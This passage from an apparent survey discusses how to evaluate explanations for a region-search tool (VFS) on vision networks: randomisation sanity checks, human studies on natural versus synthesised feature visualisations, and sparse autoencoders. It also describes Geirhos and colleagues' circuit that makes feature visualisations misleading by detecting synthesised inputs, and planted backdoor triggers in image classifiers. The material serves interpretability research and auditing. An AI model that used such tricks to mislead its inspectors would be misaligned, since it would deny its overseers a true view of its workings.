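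Researchers were still using the test in 2026, but treated it as a minimum requirement. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a kind of heatmap that can look like the output of an edge detector, so the paper tests it by randomising all the weights of a network and comparing the maps for 100 photographs. The areas marked before and after hardly overlapped, with an average IoU of 0.04. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers chosen at random and also checks whether heatmaps change when the picture's pixels are shuffled.

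*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges "important shortcomings" in tests that randomise a network from the top down, and uses one only as a "complementary diagnostic tool". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the two tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for what people want to do with it. The disagreement in 2026 was mostly about how much a pass or a fail proves. The experiments with people support caution about a pass, because people learned little more from Grad-CAM, which had passed the test, than from PoolNet's heatmap, which doesn't depend on the classifier.

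### Would similar images pass?

Region search would fail the first step of Adebayo and colleagues' test. Suppose a user highlights the snow in front of the car and searches with ResNet-50's conv5 features, then replaces only the final layer's weights with random numbers. The network now labels pictures almost at random, but VFS returns the same regions with the same scores, because the final layer comes after conv5. A Grad-CAM map would change, since it uses the final layer's weights. The neighbours in the 2021 experiment would usually change too, because they came from the predicted category.

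VFS is only meant to show how the network represents a region at one layer, so this doesn't count against it. A fair test would randomise the layers up to and including the one the user searches.

With a random network, most of the results would probably change. The two trained networks, SimCLR's and the supervised one, shared fewer than one in five of their nearest neighbours, and a random network would probably share fewer still. Some matches could remain, because a random network computes its features from the same pixels, so two nearly identical pictures will still have nearly identical features. This is likely to happen with the bushes in iWildCam, which the same camera photographed repeatedly. If a random network finds the same bushes, the match isn't evidence of what the trained network learned.

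Yona and Greenfeld's objection also applies here. For example, if a user highlights a red fire engine, a random network and a trained network might both find other fire engines, the first because they are red and the second because they are fire engines. A better test would use a query that separates the two explanations, such as a yellow fire engine in a dataset with many red fire engines and many yellow taxis.

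For the test with shuffled labels, a researcher could train one ResNet-50 on correct labels and another on shuffled ones, then use each to search for images similar to the same patch of snow. If both returned ski slopes, the resemblance between snow and ski slopes would not depend on the link between pictures and labels. The test would not apply to a network trained with SimCLR, which uses no labels.

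*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applied the first test to heatmaps that explain how similar two vectors are, which is closer to region search. In an example with a bee and a fly, the researchers randomised the layers one after another. The correlation between the new and original heatmaps stayed between −0.24 and 0.30, so the maps had changed a lot. When they randomised single layers on their own, the correlation was about 0.1 for three of the layers but 0.51 for another and 0.92 for the last. A heatmap can therefore depend strongly on the network as a whole but hardly at all on one particular layer.

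A VFS user could run a similar check by randomising one layer at a time and counting how many of the top 5, 50 and 500 results stay the same. Looking at the pictures wouldn't be enough, because a random network will also return regions that resemble the query in some way, and people are good at finding reasons why two pictures look alike.

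## Real images against synthesised images in experiments with people

In the bird and dog studies, people judged a network's labels. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether example images help people predict what happens inside a network before it assigns a label. They compared images synthesised by feature visualisation with ordinary photographs, which they had included only as a simple baseline, and were surprised to find that the photographs helped more. This is encouraging for VFS, which also explains a network with real images, but the photographs in the experiment explained only one channel at a time.

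### Which photograph activates the channel?

The network was Inception V1, for which Olah and colleagues had developed their visualisations. Borowski and colleagues defined a channel's activation for each picture as the average of its values over all cells.

Participants saw two sets of nine reference images, one on each side of the screen. One set activated a channel strongly, and the other activated it as little as possible. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, one from each end of the channel's activation range. Participants had to pick the one that activated the channel strongly, so guessing would be right half the time. For example, if the strong references showed striped fabric and the weak ones showed plain walls, a participant would choose a zebra over a lake.

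The reference images were either photographs from ImageNet's validation set or synthesised images, which were constrained so that they didn't all look alike. The two new pictures were always photographs. Borowski and colleagues chose them from the extremes of activation to make the task as easy as possible, because they wanted to estimate the most people could learn from the references. With nine references on each side, the strongly activating photograph ranked between 91st and 110th out of 50,000.

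Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment. They answered questions about 45 channels with photographs as references, with synthesised images as references and with no references. The new photographs for a channel differed between these three conditions, so participants couldn't reuse a remembered answer from another condition. In a few questions, the new photographs were copies of the reference images, which showed whether people were paying attention. The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them without expertise, and varied the number of references shown.

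| Reference images | Photographs | Synthesised images |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 92 ± 2 | 82 ± 4 |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 91 ± 3 | 72 ± 4 |
| One strong, second experiment | 73 ± 4 | 64 ± 5 |

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, plus or minus two standard errors. Without reference images, people scored close to chance, so they learned something from both kinds of image. With photographs, they also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and were more confident when they were right. Experts did no better than lay people. Photographs had the advantage even for channels that the researchers picked because their synthesised images looked easy to interpret.

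The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. Accuracy with photographs was almost the same in both experiments, but accuracy with synthesised images was ten points lower in the second, which used different people and a different selection of channels.

Participants did better when they saw more reference images, and when they saw weakly activating images as well as strongly activating ones. VFS shows only the most similar regions. Adding some low-scoring regions might make it easier to see what the top results have in common, but nobody has tested this for region search.

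*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a measure called explanation utility that makes experiments like this easier to compare:

$$U = P(\text{correct}\mid\text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct}\mid\text{no explanation}).$$

If accuracy without references was 50 percent, the first experiment gives a utility of about 0.42 for photographs and 0.32 for synthesised images.

An obvious objection is that a photograph is easier to match to other photographs than to a synthesised image. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how networks respond to natural pictures. That is a good reason to ask about photographs, but it doesn't show that the participants understood the channel. They could match a zebra to other zebras without knowing whether the channel responds to the stripes, the legs or the dry grass.

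### Predicting what happens when part of a picture is covered

Supporters of feature visualisation think its main advantage is that a synthesised image should contain only what activates the channel, whereas a photograph also contains whatever usually appears with it. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, for example, nearly all the photographs that activate it will show whole dog faces.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested whether synthesised images help people understand what causes a channel to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each partly covered by a plain square about 40 percent as wide as the picture. They placed the square in one copy to make the activation as low as possible, and in the other to keep it as high as possible. Participants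 were asked to choose the copy that activated the channel more. For example, someone who knew that a channel responded to eyes would choose the copy in which the eyes were still visible.

The results come from 250 people recruited online, 50 for each of five conditions:

- nine synthesised images;
- nine photographs;
- five photographs and four synthesised images;
- nine photographs in which everything was blurred except the square area that activated the channel most;
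- no reference images.

People given no references were right 60 ± 3 percent of the time. Synthesised images raised this to 67 ± 4 percent, and accuracy with the other three kinds of reference averaged between 66 and 67 percent. Each kind was significantly better than no references, but none was significantly better than the others. The utility was therefore only about 0.07. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that synthesised images gave people no better understanding of causes than much simpler alternatives.

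Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the low scores. Two of the researchers took the test and scored at most six points higher than the online participants. The group also repeated part of the 2020 experiment online, and photographs again helped more, so the change of task, rather than the move online, probably removed the photographs' advantage.

Some rules that use no reference images came close to the participants' accuracy. Always choosing the copy in which the square hides the less varied area, such as plain sky, was right 63 percent of the time. Choosing the copy that leaves the main object most visible was also right 63 percent of the time, when the researchers averaged the results of the three people who had judged visibility. When the researchers used the three people's majority vote instead, this rule was right about 70 percent of the time, slightly more often than participants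 were with any kind of reference. People could therefore have done fairly well by assuming that the main object mattered, without learning anything about the channel.

The participants also often disagreed with each other. Zimmermann and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two people give the same answer and $p_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. The average values were at most 0.40. A value of 0.40 would mean that two people agreed on 70 percent of the questions, if each chose the left and right picture equally often. People who saw synthesised images were relatively inconsistent with one another. Two VFS users could also disagree about what the regions on the same page of results have in common, so it would be useful to have several people describe the results independently.

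The condition with blurred photographs is the most relevant to VFS, because VFS also marks the part of each picture that matched. Participants saw which area activated the channel most in nine photographs, and still couldn't predict the effect of covering part of a tenth much better than people who saw whole photographs. For the car on snow, this suggests that a user couldn't reliably predict from marked patches of ski slope how the features would change if the snow were covered. The user can cover the snow and recompute the features instead.

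The test was limited because it included only 18 channels and a large square can hide several things at once. In some questions, the two squares had fairly similar effects on the activation, which left participants little to detect. Accuracy tended to be higher when the effects differed more. The squares could also have disturbed the network in unusual ways. To check this, the researchers compared the network's five most likely labels before and after covering part of each image, and found agreement for 97.8 percent of the images. This result is weaker evidence about individual channels than about the labels.

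### More networks and less extreme pictures

Both studies used a single, fairly old network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the original task with nine networks, including ResNet-50, more recent designs and networks trained on 400 million images. More than 1,900 people took part, and 76,000 of their answers passed the quality checks. Those answers covered 767 channels or similar units.

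Photographs helped people more than synthesised images did for every network where the researchers tested both. They didn't test synthesised images for the two vision transformers because they thought the available synthesis method was hard to justify. They also included a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images, which other researchers had expected to produce clearer visualisations. Its synthesised images helped people more than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs still helped much more.

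Earlier researchers had mostly tuned feature visualisation for Inception V1, so it might have performed badly on other networks only because of poor settings. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore adjusted the settings for each channel and made sure the synthesised images activated it at least as strongly as any photograph. People still learned less from the synthesised images than from photographs, so high activation alone doesn't make an image a good explanation.

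With photographs, people answered correctly about 80 percent of the time for all nine networks. Larger networks and larger training sets made little difference, and the newer designs did slightly worse than Inception V1. VFS users therefore can't assume that a more accurate network will have features that are easier to interpret.

Accuracy dropped when the new photographs activated the channel less strongly. For two of the networks, the researchers kept the same references but took the strongly activating photograph from the 99th percentile. Such a photograph still produces a strong response, but 1 percent of ImageNet's training photographs, nearly 13,000, would produce a stronger one. Accuracy fell steeply with natural references and was close to chance with synthesised ones. The researchers tested only natural references with photographs from the 95th and 85th percentiles, and accuracy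 fell further.

The less extreme photographs could have activated the channel for a different reason, which would have made the question unfair. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the distribution of activations for signs of this and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of very strong responses. But several causes can together produce a smooth distribution. If a channel responds strongly to dog faces and moderately to car bodies, the two groups of activations may overlap too much to form separate peaks.

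Five results from a VFS search of 50,000 images are even more extreme, since they come from at most 0.01 percent of the images. They may all show ski slopes, while the results around rank 500 show white walls and bed sheets. A VFS user could therefore sample several parts of the ranking to see whether the network groups the snow with winter scenery in general or only with a few unusually similar pictures.

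### How a synthesised image can mislead

A synthesised image can also have nothing to do with how a network processes photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, demonstrated this by adding a small circuit to Inception V1. It used an existing unit $F$ that responded to feathers and another, $D$, that responded to doughnuts. They trained a third, $E$, to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image, including the unfinished images that appear during synthesis. With ReLU functions and a large constant $k$, the circuit can be written as

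$$B=\mathrm{ReLU}(D-kE),\qquad C=\mathrm{ReLU}(F-k(1-E)),\qquad A=B+C.$$

Suppose $k$ is 100. For a photograph of feathers with $F=8$, $D=1$ and $E=1$, $B$ is zero and $A$ equals 8, the same as the feather unit. During synthesis $E$ is 0, so $C$ is zero and $A$ follows the doughnut unit. A program that searches for the image with the highest value of $A$ will produce an image of a doughnut, even though $A$ responds to feathers in every photograph.

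Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.15 to 68.74 percent. With a second method, they made all 512 channels in one layer of ResNet-50 produce nearly the same synthesised image without changing the network's accuracy.

Few people would sabotage a network in this way, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered Inception V1. They synthesised an image for each category and compared how it and real photographs activated the earlier layers. If a synthesised cat shows what the network looks for in cats, it should activate roughly the same channels as photographs of cats. They put the similarities on a common scale:

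$$r=\frac{s_{\text{synthesised}}-s_{\text{different}}}{s_{\text{same}}-s_{\text{different}}}.$$

Here $s_{\text{same}}$ is the similarity between photographs of the same category, $s_{\text{different}}$ between photographs of different categories, and $s_{\text{synthesised}}$ between a category's photographs and its synthesised image. A value of 1 would mean that the synthesised cat resembles photographs of cats as much as they resemble each other, and a value of 0 would mean that it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does. The values were close to zero through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

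Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. That seems too strong. Participants in the 2020 experiment were right 82 percent of the time with synthesised images, so these images clearly contain some information about how channels respond to photographs. The two results are compatible because a synthesised image may contain a recognisable stripe or eye but still activate most earlier channels in an unusual way.

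Geirhos and colleagues' mathematical argument applies more widely. If a user knows only the images that give a channel its highest and lowest values, the channel's responses to other images could be almost anything. Suppose the values range from 0 to 1, with feathers at the top and a blank wall at the bottom. A photograph of a pigeon might score 0.9 in one channel and 0.1 in another, even though both channels have the same two extreme images. Guessing 0.5 for every image is never wrong by more than 0.5, and Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error, or even a correct answer about which extreme a new image is closer to.

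A trained network is not the worst possible function, so example images can still be useful without such a guarantee. But participants faced the same gap when the photographs were less extreme, and using real images at the extremes doesn't close it.

Photographs can be misleading too. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) retrained networks, penalising changes in their outputs, so that both the photographs and the synthesised images that most activated the networks' channels changed completely.

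VFS results can change without any retraining. Suppose someone multiplies all the weights and the constant of one filter by ten and divides the next layer's weights for that channel by ten. ReLU keeps the factor of ten intact, so the two changes cancel and every label stays the same. The neighbours, however, may be different:

| | Before | Similarity to query | After | Similarity to query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
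| Query | (2, 1) | 1 | (2, 10) | 1 |
| First candidate | (2, 0) | 0.89 | (2, 0) | 0.20 |
| Second candidate | (0, 1) | 0.45 | (0, 10) | 0.98 |

This concern also applies to ordinary networks, because each channel's scale depends partly on how training happened to go. A user could check by dividing each channel by its typical value in the search dataset and repeating the search. If the ski slopes disappear from the results, they were there mainly because of the scale of a few channels.

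### What the search dataset leaves out

An advantage of synthesis is that it can show patterns that appear in none of the photographs in the dataset being searched. The network may respond to such a pattern more strongly than to anything else, and a user who only searches would never find out.

A planted backdoor, such as the pattern that made Yang and colleagues' network label images "tench", is a clear case where synthesised images could help. A user with clean photographs would have no reason to highlight the pattern, and a search would return fish. An image synthesised for "tench" might show the pattern, since adding it raises the score. Testing this requires a network with a trigger that the experimenters know and the participants don't. Stephen Casper and colleagues built such a benchmark in 2023 by planting triggers in an image classifier. Borowski and Zimmermann's group couldn't measure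 this advantage because they asked participants only about photographs from ImageNet.

Synthesis can also separate things that always appear together in the dataset, such as feathers and beaks, an example from Zimmermann and colleagues (2023). The 2021 experiment is evidence that people don't gain much from this in practice, but it tested only one visualisation method and a crude way of covering pictures.

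The closest matches may only be the best that the dataset has, as with the cow among horses. Without winter photographs, the snow in front of the car might match white walls, even if the same network would return ski slopes from another collection. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found a similar problem in the language model BERT in 2021. The sentences that most activated part of the network seemed to share one meaning in one collection of text and a different meaning in another.

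Users of VFS can test for this by searching two datasets from different sources with the same highlighted region. Searching two random halves of one dataset as well shows how much the results differ by chance. If both halves return mostly ski slopes but the second dataset returns white walls, the user should count the winter scenes in each dataset, as with the cows in iWildCam. The user can also add a few winter scenes to the second dataset. If these rank at the top, the search returned white walls only because the dataset had no better matches.

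For such cases, Geirhos and colleagues recommend always combining synthesised images with real ones, and using synthesised images to come up with ideas rather than to confirm them. For example, a VFS user could synthesise an image that produces the same features as the highlighted snow. If it contained a pattern that none of the neighbours had, the user could add that pattern to photographs and measure whether their features moved closer to those of the snow. In the 2021 experiment, mixing real and synthesised images was no better than using either kind alone, but participants could only look at the images, not test their ideas.

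### From one channel to all of them

The photographs in these experiments showed what activates one channel, whereas VFS compares hundreds of channels at once. Borowski and colleagues ranked photographs by how strongly they activated the channel, while VFS ranks images by cosine similarity. Cosine similarity would not work for a single channel in a single cell, because any two positive numbers have a similarity of exactly 1. With several channels, a faint version of a pattern can be a perfect match in VFS, but it would rank low in a search for strong activations.

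VFS results also don't show which channels caused a match. Suppose the highlighted snow has the vector (4, 3, 0), where the first channel responds to white surfaces, the second to smooth ones and the third to straight edges. A white fence with the vector (4, 0, 3) has a similarity of 16/25 = 0.64, all of it from whiteness. A grey pavement with the vector (0, 5, 0) has a similarity of 15/25 = 0.6, all of it from smoothness. The user sees two results with almost the same score and may look for something they have in common.

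A program could report this, because the similarity is a sum over channels as well as over cells. For a mask of ones, channel $k$ contributes

$$s_k=\frac{\sum_p a_{pk}\,b_{pk}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert},$$

where $a_{pk}$ and $b_{pk}$ are its values at matching cells of the two regions. Ulrich and Fong don't include this step in their method, but it would need only the features that VFS already stores. The user could then look at the photographs that activate the largest contributors, which is the kind of explanation that Borowski and colleagues tested. However, the ten largest contributors might explain only a small part of the match, as Stylianou and colleagues found for a face-recognition network.

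The channels themselves may also be hard to interpret, like Olah and colleagues' unit that responds to both animal faces and car bodies. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that their task assumes a network stores each feature in its own channel. People did better than chance, so the assumption can't be entirely wrong, but a network may also spread a feature over many channels.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions $\mathbf{d}_j$ and rewrites each cell's vector as a sum of just a few of them:

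$$\mathbf{a}\approx\sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j .$$

Most of the weights $f_j$ are zero for any one cell. Suppose cat faces have the direction (1, 2) and car bodies (1, 0), so the first channel responds to both. A cell with the vector (3, 4) then contains two parts cat face and one part car body. A region search could compare these weights instead of the channels. It could then list the features that two regions share, or let the user search for just one of those features.

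That would show more directly than a page of pictures why two regions matched, but someone would still have to work out what each learned feature means. This is usually done from the images that activate the feature most, so the result again depends on the dataset and on extreme examples. The sum is also only approximate, and two regions could match because of something it leaves out.

Software can help judge which features have a clear meaning. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) converts a feature's example images into representations of what they show, then uses these to measure how clear their common theme is and whether they include several distinct themes. It also measures how similar two features are and how much the features in a set duplicate one another. User studies compared some of these measures with people's judgements. The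 clarity measure could be useful for VFS too, since a page of neighbours is also a set of example images. A low value would indicate that the regions may have no common theme, though a program that represents images differently from the network might miss the theme that the network uses.

An experiment with people could test region search much as Borowski and colleagues tested single channels. Participants would see a highlighted region and its neighbours, then choose which of two new regions had features more similar to the highlighted one. A control group would see the highlighted region without the neighbours. This control is essential because people could often answer just by choosing the region that looks more like the highlighted one. In the 2020 experiment, by contrast, participants without references had nothing to base their choice on.

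The new regions should come from several parts of the ranking, and some should look like the highlighted region to people but have different internal features in the network. For the car on snow, one might be a white bed sheet and the other a muddy ski track. If people who saw the neighbours did no better than the control group, they would have learned nothing from the neighbours that they couldn't see in the highlighted region.
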